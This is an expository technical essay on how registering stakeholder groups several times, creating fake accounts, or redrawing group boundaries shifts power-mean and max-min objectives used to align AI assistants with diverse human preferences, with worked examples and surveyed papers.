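# Manipulating aggregated AI objectives by splitting, cloning or merging stakeholder groups

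## Power-mean objectives, group weights, and what splitting, cloning and merging mean

An AI assistant that serves many people usually runs on one policy, a rule that gives the probability of every possible answer to each prompt. These people disagree about which answers are good, so the developer has to combine their rewards into one objective. Many proposals first summarise each stakeholder group, meaning a set of people, by one number, and then combine the groups' numbers, often in a way that favours groups that are doing badly. The outcome therefore depends on how people are grouped, and someone who can change the grouping can change the assistant's behaviour even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

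Suppose an assistant answers medical questions for two groups. Members of the direct group get a reward of 1 from a short, plain answer and 0 from one full of caveats. Members of the caveat group have the opposite rewards. The developer chooses the share x of answers that carry caveats, so the direct group's average reward is 1 − x and the caveat group's is x. The developer maximises the product of the two rewards, a standard compromise rule known as the Nash product. The product (1 − x)x is largest at x = 1/2, where each group's average reward is 0.5. Now the caveat group re-registers as four groups with the same preferences. The product becomes (1 − x)x⁴, which is largest at x = 4/5. The caveat group's reward rises to 0.8 and the direct group's falls to 0.2, although nobody lied about a preference and no new person joined.

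### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The rewards in such a scheme typically come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading AI laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). The developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and records which one they prefer, then uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores every answer. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))), so a larger gap in scores means a more predictable choice. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, normally with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons to fit a single reward function.

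Pooling loses information that matters when people really disagree. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half of a population assigns rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 to answers A, B and C, and the other half assigns 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled comparisons, every answer beats every other half the time, so a single reward model cannot identify B as the compromise and may by chance favour A or C, which gives half the people a reward of 0. If the developer keeps the two halves' comparisons separate, learns a reward function for each, and maximises the product or the minimum of the two rewards, B is chosen. Maximising the plain average would not single out B even with separate reward functions, since all three answers average 1/2.

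When groups differ in size, the larger one tends to win outright. In an example from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, and a model trained on the averaged preferences optimises for directness. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a welfare guarantee for the whole population does not carry over to subgroups. In their test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group under a policy learned for everyone at once could have had 28% more welfare from the best fixed policy chosen for that group alone. Their method, which serves different groups different mixtures, cut the figure to 8%. But that method relies on personalisation, so a developer who must ship one shared policy still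 has to decide how much each group's reward counts.

Group-based objectives are one answer to that problem. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey the proposals, including social welfare functions, Nash bargaining and methods that protect the worst-off group. They conclude that these methods improve fairness and reduce dominance by one party, but that the results depend strongly on which welfare function the developer picks.

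### From each person's reward to one objective

Zhong and colleagues describe the procedure most explicitly. Their unit is the party, a persistent source of preferences that may be one individual or a stakeholder group in which several people supply comparisons. They learn a reward function for each party, and a policy's value to that party is the average reward the policy earns under that function. A welfare function then combines these values, one per party, into a single score for the policy. *APPA* (2026), which trains one model on feedback from several groups, uses the same structure for evaluation: it averages each group's reward over all test questions, then reports the mean and the minimum of the group averages. Each group contributes one number, regardless of its size.

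The welfare function in most of this work is a power mean. For group rewards u₁, u₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1, the weighted power mean with exponent p is

$$M_p(u;w)=\Big(\sum_i w_i\,u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\quad (p\neq 0),\qquad M_0(u;w)=\prod_i u_i^{\,w_i}.$$

The exponent p sets the objective's inequality aversion, or how far it favours the worse off. At p = 1 the formula is the arithmetic mean, and a point of reward counts the same whoever receives it. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, and with equal weights maximising it is the same as maximising the Nash product. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum, and maximising it means choosing the policy whose worst-off group does best, which is the max-min objective. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proves that for fixed rewards and weights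 the value never falls as p rises. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2024) places the arithmetic mean and the minimum at two ends of a spectrum, with "prioritarian" views, which give the worse off extra weight without ignoring anyone else, in between.

Suppose three groups A, B and C get rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and weigh one third each.

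- At p = 1 the mean is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.5.
- At p = 0 it is the cube root of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is about 0.431.
- At p = −1 it is 3/(1/0.2 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.8) = 3/8.25, about 0.364.
- At minus infinity it is 0.2.

The drop from 0.5 is the objective's penalty for inequality. The penalty also appears in the gradient. A small gain for group i raises the objective in proportion to wᵢuᵢ^(p−1), so with equal weights and p = 0, a gain for A counts four times as much as the same gain for C. At p = −1, it counts sixteen times as much.

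These figures are meaningful only if a reward of 0.2 means something in itself. Comparisons between answers reveal only differences in reward, so someone has to choose the zero point. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to every reward to keep all values positive, and they note that a different constant can lead to a different best policy. Adding 1 to each of the three rewards gives a geometric mean of 1.480 and an arithmetic mean of 1.5. The penalty for the same inequality falls from 0.069 to 0.020, even though p is still 0.

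### Who counts as a group, and how much each group weighs

Two decisions come before the choice of p, and papers often discuss both only briefly. The first is who counts as a group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three human references a developer can judge a model against: the aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Each yields a different list of numbers from the same people. Zhong and colleagues take the set of parties as given. Brodkey and colleagues also fix their groups before training, but allow them to overlap, so one user may belong to several.

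The other decision is the weights. Under equal group weights every group counts the same, whatever its size. Under population weights every group counts in proportion to its number of members, or in practice to its number of accounts. Zhong and colleagues use equal weights and call this "a modeling and normative choice". Say that A has 20 members, B has 30 and C has 50. The power means of the same three rewards are then:

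| Exponent p | Equal group weights | Population weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.590 |
| 0 | 0.431 | 0.527 |
| −1 | 0.364 | 0.449 |
| minus infinity | 0.200 | 0.200 |

A level policy that gives every group 0.5 scores 0.5 in every row and column. At p = 0, a developer who uses equal weights picks the level policy over this lopsided one (0.5 against 0.431), while a developer who uses population weights picks the lopsided one (0.527 against 0.5), even though both are equally averse to inequality.

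The last row is the exception, because the minimum does not depend on the weights. *Who Should We Listen to More* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for large negative exponents. The paper studies how to allocate a limited budget of human labels, and its objective aggregates measures of how accurately the training labels represent each persona (an individual described by a user profile). Weight and exponent are separate settings. In one configuration, a designated tenth of the personas get double weight, which raises their share of the total from 10% to about 18%. But if a single allocation does best by the worst-served persona, that allocation is optimal for both the weighted and the unweighted objective once the exponent is negative enough.

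Weights can also change during training. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method that keeps reweighting the groups according to recorded scores of how well the model has served each so far, and reports better results for the worst-served groups without a loss overall.

### Splitting, cloning and merging

Splitting means that one group registers as several. The split is even if every part has the same rewards, and uneven otherwise. The caveat group in the medical example split evenly. Cloning means adding groups or accounts that copy the preferences of an existing group. Merging means that several groups register as one, and the developer scores them by their average.

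Where registration is open, the members of a group can split or merge it themselves, for instance by founding four associations in place of one or by joining a larger federation. An outside actor can clone a group without belonging to it, by using Sybil accounts (accounts that one actor secretly controls) to copy the group's preferences. The organiser who draws up the list of groups can split and merge at will, and may do so without any thought of manipulation. For example, sorting users by region instead of by country merges all the countries of a region. Cloning is possible even where each individual is a separate party, because one individual can hold two accounts, but there are then no groups left to split or merge.

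People report their preferences truthfully in all of these moves. Misreporting is a separate problem, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that later work has shown methods like theirs to be vulnerable to it. Their guarantees assume that feedback is not strategic and that the developer observes the parties' identities, which persist over time. Splitting, cloning and merging undermine the assumption about identities. Two older requirements are related to cloning. Independence of clones, from voting theory, concerns copies of the options rather than of the voters. Population monotonicity, from bargaining theory, requires that nobody already present gains when a newcomer arrives to share the same resources.

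### Changing the weights and changing the scores

A move can change either the weights in a power mean or the scores it averages.

When all groups have equal weight, splitting one evenly changes the weights but not the rewards. If group C, with its reward of 0.8, registers as four groups, there are six groups in total and C's members hold four sixths of the weight instead of one third. At p = 0, this raises the lopsided policy's score from 0.431 to 0.587, which beats the level policy's 0.5. At p = −1, the score rises from 0.364 to exactly 0.5, a tie. At p = −∞, it stays at 0.2. Across these three cases, the gain shrinks as inequality aversion grows.

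The same split has no effect if C's four parts share C's old weight. Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, makes this an axiom called weighted decomposability, under which dividing a group into parts with equal reward and the same total weight must not change the aggregate. He writes that it would be "perverse" not to assume it. Together with six other axioms, it implies that the aggregate must be a weighted power mean. Population weights automatically keep the total weight the same, since the parts together have as many members as the original group.

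Economists who measure inequality of opportunity have arrived at the same arrangement. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues, 2026) divides a population into types, for example by parental income, and weights each type by its share of the population. Its welfare measure is −(1/θ) ln Σ qₛe^(−θUₛ), where qₛ is the share of type s, Uₛ its expected utility and θ the aversion to unequal opportunity. Splitting a type into two halves with the same expected utility leaves the measure unchanged, because the two new terms add up to the old one.

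Population weights can still be manipulated by inflating the member count. If someone adds 50 Sybil accounts that copy C, C appears to have 100 of 150 members. At p = −1, this raises the lopsided policy's score under population weights from 0.449 to 0.526, above the level policy's score.

Population weights do not prevent manipulation through uneven splits and mergers, because these change the group scores. Suppose that B's 30 members are 20 people who get 0.7 from the lopsided policy and 10 who get 0.1, which average to B's score of 0.5. If the ten are registered separately, the total weight of B's people stays at 30%, but the formula now uses 0.7 and 0.1 instead of 0.5. At p = 0, the lopsided policy's score drops from 0.527 to 0.479, and the level policy now wins if it gives both parts of B 0.5. Merging has the opposite effect. If A joins C, the combined group of 70 has an average of 0.629,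 and the lopsided policy's max-min score rises from 0.2 to B's score of 0.5, while A's members still get 0.2. Under equal weights, a merger also changes the weights, since B now counts for a half instead of a third. Sybil accounts can also change a score if their owner plants them in someone else's group to raise or lower its average.

At one end of the range of p, the arithmetic mean with population weights stays the same however the groups are drawn, because an average of group averages weighted by size is the average over all accounts. But every extra account changes it. At the other end, extra copies of an existing group don't affect the minimum, but redrawing one boundary can change it completely. Objectives in between are vulnerable to both kinds of manipulation, to degrees that depend on p.

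The ten people inside B may be speakers of a dialect that the assistant handles badly, and registering them separately may be the first time anyone measures how badly. This case is realistic, since *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites evidence that models mispredict the preferences of minority annotators even when they capture the majority's well. But the separate registration also helps group A, whose reward rises from 0.2 to 0.5 if the level policy wins. If a member of A went through B's records and proposed the ten people with the lowest rewards as a "community", the weights, the scores and the result of 0.479 would all be the same, so the formula cannot be used to distinguish the two cases. Whoever has to accept or refuse the new group needs other evidence, such as whether the ten have anything in common besides their low rewards,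 and whether somebody defined the group before or after seeing those rewards.

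## Multi-party reward training: how much extra groups gain at each level of inequality aversion

Zhong and colleagues train one policy for several parties, using a welfare function that counts each listed party once. Their method is well suited to measuring how much a group could gain by being listed several times.

### What the multi-party method proves

The developer holds a separate set of comparisons for each of M parties. A party's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and the answer, plus a constant that is the same for every party. The parties weigh the features differently, but their weights all lie in a common space of r dimensions, with r much smaller than d. Comparisons from one party therefore help to estimate the rewards of the others.

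The developer fits all the rewards together and builds a confidence set around each party's estimate, containing the reward functions that are plausible given the comparisons. The algorithm then scores each candidate policy by its welfare under the least favourable rewards in those sets and picks the policy with the highest score. This pessimism matters when few comparisons cover some kind of answer, because its estimated reward can be high by luck, and a policy optimized for that estimate would do badly.

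The main theorem bounds how far the chosen policy falls short of the best deterministic policy (one that gives a single fixed answer to each prompt). With n comparisons per party, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of welfare is at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)},$$

where C* measures how well the comparisons cover the answers that the best policy would give. The bound has the same form for the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean and the minimum. For the geometric mean, Zhong and colleagues also prove approximate Pareto efficiency, which means that no other policy could raise one party's reward by more than a small fraction without lowering someone else's.

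All of these guarantees hold for a given list of parties. Zhong and colleagues describe the parties and their weights as "externally specified" and say they do not analyse unequal weights. If a group registers four times, the theorem guarantees a policy close to the best one for the longer list. Pareto efficiency doesn't protect the other groups either. In the medical example from the introduction, every share x of answers with caveats is Pareto efficient, because any change that helps one group hurts the other.

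The theorem assumes that the parties are diverse, but this does not prevent cloning. It requires only that the parties' feature weights together cover all r dimensions in a reasonably balanced way, and Zhong and colleagues say explicitly that two parties may have similar preferences. The measure of balance is a condition number, the ratio between the best-covered and worst-covered dimensions. If r parties each cover a different dimension equally well, the ratio is 1, and registering one of them k times raises it to k. The assumption only requires the ratio to stay below some constant, so it allows a party to be registered four times.

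The method does stop parties from gaining influence by the cruder means of submitting more comparisons. In one simulation, Zhong and colleagues create 24 parties in three clusters of eight, and half the parties in each cluster supply twice as many comparisons as the others. A baseline that pools all comparisons gives the more active parties twice the weight of the others. Under the multi-party method, extra comparisons make a party's reward estimate more precise but leave its weight at 1/24. Someone who wants more influence therefore has an incentive to spread labels across several names rather than submit more under one.

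### The gain from cloning

In the medical assistant example, let A be the caveat group and B the direct group. A's average reward is x and B's is 1 − x. Even a deterministic policy can produce any share x if there are many prompts, by adding caveats on some and not others. A then registers as k identical groups, and all registered groups have equal weight. Zhong and colleagues do not calculate A's gain, but it follows from their welfare formula in a few lines.

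The developer maximises the power mean of k copies of x and one copy of 1 − x. For p below 1 and different from 0, the best x solves

$$k\,x^{p-1}=(1-x)^{p-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{x}{1-x}=k^{1/(1-p)}.$$

At p = 0 the developer maximises k ln x + ln(1 − x), which gives x/(1 − x) = k. This agrees with the general formula for A's reward, x = kˢ/(kˢ + 1), where s = 1/(1 − p). When k = 1, A's reward is one half for every p below 1.

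| Exponent p | A's reward with 2 registrations | With 4 | With 10 | Registrations A needs to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 9 |
| −1 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 81 |
| −5 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 531,441 |
| minus infinity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no number is enough |

This pattern arises because clones multiply A's influence on the objective by a fixed factor k, while A's own success reduces that influence. A small gain for A counts k·x^(p−1), and a small gain for B counts (1 − x)^(p−1). As x rises, A's term shrinks and B's grows, and both happen faster when p is lower. Suppose the policy is at x = 0.8 and A has four registrations (k = 4). At p = 0, a gain for A counts 4/0.8 = 5 and a gain for B counts 1/0.2 = 5, so the policy doesn't change. At p = −1, the figures are 4/0.64 = 6.25 and 1/0.04 = 25, so the developer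 shifts the policy back towards B until both equal 9, at x = 2/3.

At p = 1, there is no inequality aversion to limit A's gain. The sum kx + (1 − x) rises with x for any k above 1, so a single extra registration gives A everything. Without it, the developer would be indifferent between all values of x. At the other extreme, the objective is the minimum, which cloning doesn't change, so A gains nothing.

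The row for p = −5 uses the exponent that Ding and colleagues set in their work on allocating human labels.

Network engineers divide bandwidth with the same formula. *Multi-Path Alpha-Fair Resource Allocation at Scale in Distributed Software Defined Networks* (2018) assigns each connection a weight w and maximises the sum of the terms w·y^(1−α)/(1 − α), where y is the connection's bandwidth and α corresponds to 1 − p. On a single link, each connection's bandwidth is then proportional to w^(1/α), so a clone count of k has exactly the same effect as a weight of k. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) uses this equivalence in reverse, replacing each weighted citizen with a number of equal-weight clones to solve a game in which citizens with different weights divide a budget. This works for some classes of utility functions. If a developer gives every registration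 the same weight, registrants can in effect choose their own weights by registering clones.

Dropping the party labels does not stop extra accounts from gaining weight. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses ordinary pooled RLHF through its "impact", roughly the average push that training gives to each feature of the answers. Under the paper's conditions, the pooled model's impact is the weighted average of the impacts that each person's data would have alone. If A supplies data through four accounts instead of one, and B through one, A's weight rises from one half to four fifths.

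### How the zero point changes the gain

The table assumes that a group which loses completely gets a reward of 0. The constant that Zhong and colleagues add to all rewards makes cloning pay much better. Let the groups' rewards be x + c and 1 − x + c. The condition for the best policy becomes (x + c)/(1 − x + c) = kˢ, which gives

$$x=\frac{k^s(1+c)-c}{k^s+1}$$

as long as this is at most 1, and x = 1 otherwise. With four registrations and p = 0, A's share of the answers is 0.80 at c = 0, 0.86 at c = 0.1, and all of them at c = 1. At c = 1, two registrations are already enough for A to take everything at p = 0, and four are enough at p = −1.

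The method allows constants of this size because Zhong and colleagues only require the added constant to exceed the largest absolute value a reward can have before the shift. If the groups' rewards span the whole permitted range, a constant three times that value corresponds to c = 1. A developer who sets p = −1 to discourage cloning could lose most of the protection through a seemingly minor normalisation.

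In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) address a different uncertainty, the choice of p. A small change in p can lead to a very different policy, so they compute a small portfolio of policies that contains, for every p up to 1, one that comes within a chosen factor of the best achievable welfare. In a health-outreach example, three policies are enough for a factor of 0.60, and staff can compare how each one treats people of different ages and education levels before choosing. The bound on the portfolio's size depends on the required factor and the range of the rewards, and does not grow with the number of stakeholders.

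Such a menu helps a decision-maker who is unsure about p, but it doesn't correct the list of registered groups. In the two-group problem with single registrations and c = 0, the level policy x = 0.5 is optimal for every p, so the menu needs only one policy. After A registers four times, the best policies range from x = 0.5 under the minimum to x = 1 under the arithmetic mean. The decision-maker sees a seemingly wide range of reasonable compromises, but none of them favours B.

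### When the other side clones too

B can also register more than once. If A registers k times and B registers l times, the same algebra gives x/(1 − x) = (k/l)ˢ. When both register four times, A is back at one half for every p below 1. *Best of Both Worlds* (2020), a paper on dividing goods fairly, uses the term replication invariance for the general property that copying the whole problem k times leaves each copy's outcome unchanged. It proves that maximising the Nash product has this property, and that any rule with both this property and a strong form of fairness between groups must pick from the allocations that maximise the Nash product.

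The simulation with three clusters of eight parties looks the same. If the members of a cluster have similar preferences, each cluster has in effect registered eight times, so the effects cancel. With 16 parties in one cluster and 4 in each of the others, the largest cluster would hold two thirds of the weight.

Splitting can still do harm when the shares return to one half. Suppose each registration takes an amount e from its owner, measured in the same units as reward, and treat the number of registrations as continuous. A then chooses k to maximise kˢ/(kˢ + lˢ) − ek, and B does the same with l. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. When neither side can do better by changing its number, both register s/(4e) times and spend s/4. With e = 0.01 and p = 0, each group sets up 25 registrations, spends 0.25 on them, and gets the same reward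 of 0.5 that it would have had without the extra registrations. At p = −1 each spends 0.125. At p = 0.5 each spends 0.5, everything it gets from the policy. Stronger inequality aversion (lower p) therefore also reduces the waste.

The calculation assumes that both groups can register equally easily. This is unlikely if one is a trade association with a legal department and the other is a scattered group of patients with a rare disease. When one group can register more easily, the outcome doesn't return to one half.

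### Dividing a group's weight among its parts

The direct defence is to give a group a fixed weight and make its parts share it. Let A and B each have weight 1/2, and let A's k parts have weight 1/(2k) each. For p other than 0, A's contribution to the sum inside the power mean is

$$k\cdot\frac{1}{2k}\,x^p=\tfrac12\,x^p,$$

which is what A contributed before the split. At p = 0 the k factors x^(1/(2k)) multiply to x^(1/2), so again nothing changes. Even splits are therefore neutral for every p, as Cousins's axiom of weighted decomposability requires, and the level of inequality aversion no longer matters. B's reply becomes pointless too, so the contest disappears.

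*Funding Public Projects* (2020) uses such weights in a setting where several people pay into a common fund and a rule distributes the money over projects. The paper's Nash rule raises each person's utility to the power of that person's contribution, then multiplies the results. The paper points out that an unweighted version would violate decomposability and weaken the incentive to contribute, because someone who pays a small amount would have as much influence as someone who pays a large one. Under the weighted rule, a donor who divides 100 euros among four names has the same total exponent as before, because opening more accounts doesn't give the donor more money to contribute.

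An AI developer usually has no such quantity. The parts of a split group share its weight only if the developer knows that they belong together. Suppose four associations of caveat supporters apply in different months under different names, and the developer treats each as a new stakeholder with full weight. The objective then gives A 0.8 at p = 0, the same as without the defence. Uneven splits and mergers get around the defence even when the developer knows the history, because they change the groups' scores as well as their weights.

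### When the weights come from headcounts

Population weights divide a group's weight among its parts when it splits, and they look less arbitrary than a weight fixed by the developer, but they create an incentive to inflate membership. Suppose A has 100 members and B has 300. A group's weight acts like a number of clones, so the earlier formula for x applies with k = 100/300. At p = 0, A gets 1/4. If someone adds 200 fake accounts with A's preferences, the two groups appear equally large and A gets 1/2.

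| Exponent p | A's reward, 100 members against 300 | After 200 fake accounts for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| minus infinity | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A needs 200 fake accounts to reach parity at every p above minus infinity, but it gains less from parity when inequality aversion is stronger. In the last row A gains nothing because a quarter of the people already get as much as the other three quarters. B's members may find that unfair, so a developer who picks the minimum to make fake accounts useless also has to defend ignoring group size. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* says that population weighting, equal weighting and max-min objectives "encode different normative priorities". Resistance to cloning is a reason to prefer one of them, but it doesn't settle which priorities are right.

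Dividing the weight stops A from gaining by reorganising its accounts, but it doesn't limit how many accounts there are. Limiting the number requires either checking who is behind each account or adopting a rule that makes a second account useless. Voting theorists have studied this problem for longer than AI researchers have.

### Weights based on similarity

A developer who doesn't know which registrations belong together may be able to infer it from their preferences. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) sets out axioms for weights that depend on the distances between items, so that near-copies share weight instead of accumulating it. These weights were originally used to combine benchmarks, where several nearly identical tests would otherwise dominate the average. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends the idea to social media feeds. In one simulation,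 an attacker adds 20 slight variants of a target post, bringing the total to 26 posts. With equal weights, the variants would hold 20/26 of the total weight, or 77%, while with clone-robust weights they share weight with the posts close to them.

Neither paper is about training language models, but a developer could treat the parties' estimated reward functions as the items. A's four registrations would then have nearly identical reward functions and share one weight, and the developer would not need to know who founded them.

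When the items are individual people, similarity-based weights also discount real people who agree. Suppose all 100 members of A share one reward function and all 300 members of B share another. If exact copies share one weight and the rule treats the two camps symmetrically, each camp gets half the weight. The 200 fake accounts then have no effect, but neither do B's 200 additional real members, because the weighting treats 300 people who agree the same as one person with 300 accounts.

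The designer also has to decide how close two items must be before they share weight. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* counts it as an advantage that the designer must state assumptions about distance openly. An attacker who learns these assumptions could space the clones out so that they share less weight, but the clones would then have to report preferences that differ from the attacker's own, which would reduce the gain.

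### Where recent objectives get their groups

*TriAlign* (2026) also takes the groups as an input. To keep a personalised model from favouring majority or high-performing social groups, it maximises the sum of log(Rᵢ + ε) over m groups, where Rᵢ is group i's reward and ε is a small constant. A social group listed under two labels therefore contributes two logarithms to the sum. *GTAlign* (2025) trains on the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's welfare. Its two parties are fixed roles, user and assistant, so nobody can add groups.

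*Projection Optimization* (2025) considers two goals, and clones affect only the first. Each group has a target set of acceptable reward levels. Under the first goal, the developer minimises the weighted sum of the groups' squared distances from their targets, with given weights that add up to 1. Suppose A's target is x = 1, B's is x = 0, and each registration has equal weight. If A registers four times and B once, the developer minimises 4(1 − x)² + x², which gives x = 0.8, the same as the Nash product. Under the second goal, called consensus, the developer minimises the distance to the intersection of all target sets. Repeating a set does not change the intersection, so clones have no effect, much as with the minimum. But when groups disagree as A and B do, their target sets may not intersect.

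*Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) takes a power mean over rounds of interaction and treats each round as a separate user, so someone who returns ten times counts as ten users. This does little harm in that model, since every round has the same best action and users have no conflicting preferences to promote.

A remark in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a paper on dividing resources among many linked decision problems, comes closest in this literature to treating the grouping as something that can change. The paper requires the fairness measure to be concave, and gives as one reason that the value of a non-concave measure "could paradoxically increase by partitioning the groups" into subgroups. Concavity rules this out when the subgroups split the original group's weight, but not when all groups are weighted equally. Every power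 mean with p at or below 1 is concave, but in the introduction's three-group example, registering the best-off group four times raised the lopsided policy's score.

### Truthful reporting does not prevent cloning

Research on strategic behaviour in RLHF has concentrated on people who misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a fixed set of k labellers, each of whom may supply comparisons that follow a false reward function. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by doing this. They prove that neither Zhong and colleagues' method nor the max-min method is strategyproof, even though the max-min method is immune to clones. In their worst case for the multi-party method, one labeller disagrees with all the others and overstates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody. The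 resulting policy has almost no welfare, although a policy with nearly the highest possible welfare exists.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategyproof method, meaning one under which no labeller can gain by lying, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof turns each training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. They therefore propose an approximately strategyproof algorithm, which estimates each labeller's reward separately, takes the median of the estimates, and optimises a pessimistic version of it. Under additional assumptions, the incentive to lie shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons.

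A median resists exaggeration because an extreme value moves it no further than a moderate one on the same side, but extra accounts do move it. With 100 labellers from A and 300 from B, all reporting truthfully and with exact estimates, the median is B's reward function, and the policy gives B everything. Adding 200 fake accounts for A creates a tie, and one more makes the policy give A everything. The algorithm's performance guarantee improves with the number of labellers, assuming they represent the population. Fake accounts increase that number but violate the assumption.

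*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic agents and proposes treating data collection as mechanism design, the theory of setting rules for participants who pursue their own interests. One defence it suggests is to model the differences between people explicitly, so that an attacker cannot exploit the average. Group-based objectives do this, but they also give the attacker specific groups to target. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, but the limit depends on the group's share of the population, so a group can raise it by inflating its share with fake accounts.

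## Scoring by the worst-off group: splitting off and absorbing a minority

A gained nothing from extra registrations when each policy was scored by its worst-off group (the minimum), so a developer worried about fake groups might choose this rule. But the minimum depends on a single group's number, so anyone who can redraw the boundaries between groups can change which number counts. Two early systems scored by the minimum, one to train a language model and one to write guidelines for AI assistants.

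### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) begin by proving a lower bound on a group's alignment gap, which is the reward the group loses when the developer trains on everyone's pooled reward model instead of the group's own. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of the other groups. The minimum loss is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

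Their alternative learns several reward models. The developer first chooses the number of groups, and an algorithm then sorts annotators into them without anyone registering a group. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes that annotator's choices most likely, refits each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. During policy training, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group that currently has the lowest value and updates the policy towards that group's reward.

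Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, with 80% of the simulated users preferring positive film reviews and 20% preferring short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min version produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger test used the open model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. On three datasets, models trained on such pooled rewards beat the starting model in 45% to 46% of comparisons judged by the minority's standards, while models trained with the max-min objective won 56% to 60%.

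That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the annotators behind the max-min models came in equal numbers from both groups. Pooled training on equal numbers won 52% to 54% by the same standards, so a large part of the difference comes from the balance of the data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes. The smaller the minority, the worse MaxMin-RLHF did for it, and the method needed a minority of about 20% to reach rough parity between the groups. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward function is poorly estimated and the developer ends up maximising the wrong one.

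Mukherjee and colleagues keep the max-min objective but change how the rewards are learned. They treat each group's reward as a mixture of traits that all groups share, learn the traits from everyone's data, and use each group's own data only to learn its mixture. This improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. Ding and colleagues allocate labels using an objective that scores individual personas, so it has no groups to split or merge.

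### Max-min bridging agreement

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used the minimum to find common ground among members of the US public. As part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input, they wrote three sets of guidelines for AI assistants, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Participants answered open questions on an online platform and voted on each other's answers. Each person saw only a small fraction of the answers, so a model predicted the missing votes.

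The project then scored every answer i by its max-min bridging agreement,

$$b_i=\min(a_{i1},a_{i2},\dots,a_{iN}),$$

where a_ij is the share of population segment j that agrees with the answer. The segments were demographic, such as age bands, genders and political parties. GPT-4 summarised the highest-scoring answers and drafted policy clauses from them. Each clause received a justification score, the product of the bridging agreement of its best supporting answer and a measure of how strongly that answer implied the clause. A clause with values of 0.6 and 0.8 scored 0.48. From the 30 to 40 clauses on the ranked list, the organisers picked 7 to 15, which experts and a second group of participants then helped revise.

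In a final vote with about 1,000 people per topic, overall support for the three policies was 75%, 81% and 78%, and support in the least favourable of 19 segments was 70%, 75% and 72%. Republicans were the least favourable segment on vaccines. A low minimum is hard to interpret because small segments can score low by chance. If true support were 75% in every segment, a segment of 100 people would still show 70% or less about one time in seven, and the minimum is the lowest of 19 results.

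Konya and colleagues call their metric a narrow notion of consensus because it ignores segment size and depends entirely on the segment that agrees least. They propose a more flexible formula, discussed below.

### What redrawing groups does to the minimum

Suppose a group with average reward u is made up of parts with average rewards u₁, u₂, … and membership shares s₁, s₂, …. Then u = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + …, and an average is never smaller than the smallest number in it. Replacing the group with its parts can therefore only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. By the same inequality, merging groups can only raise the minimum or leave it unchanged. This holds for every policy, so it also holds for the best score that any policy can reach. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect these results.

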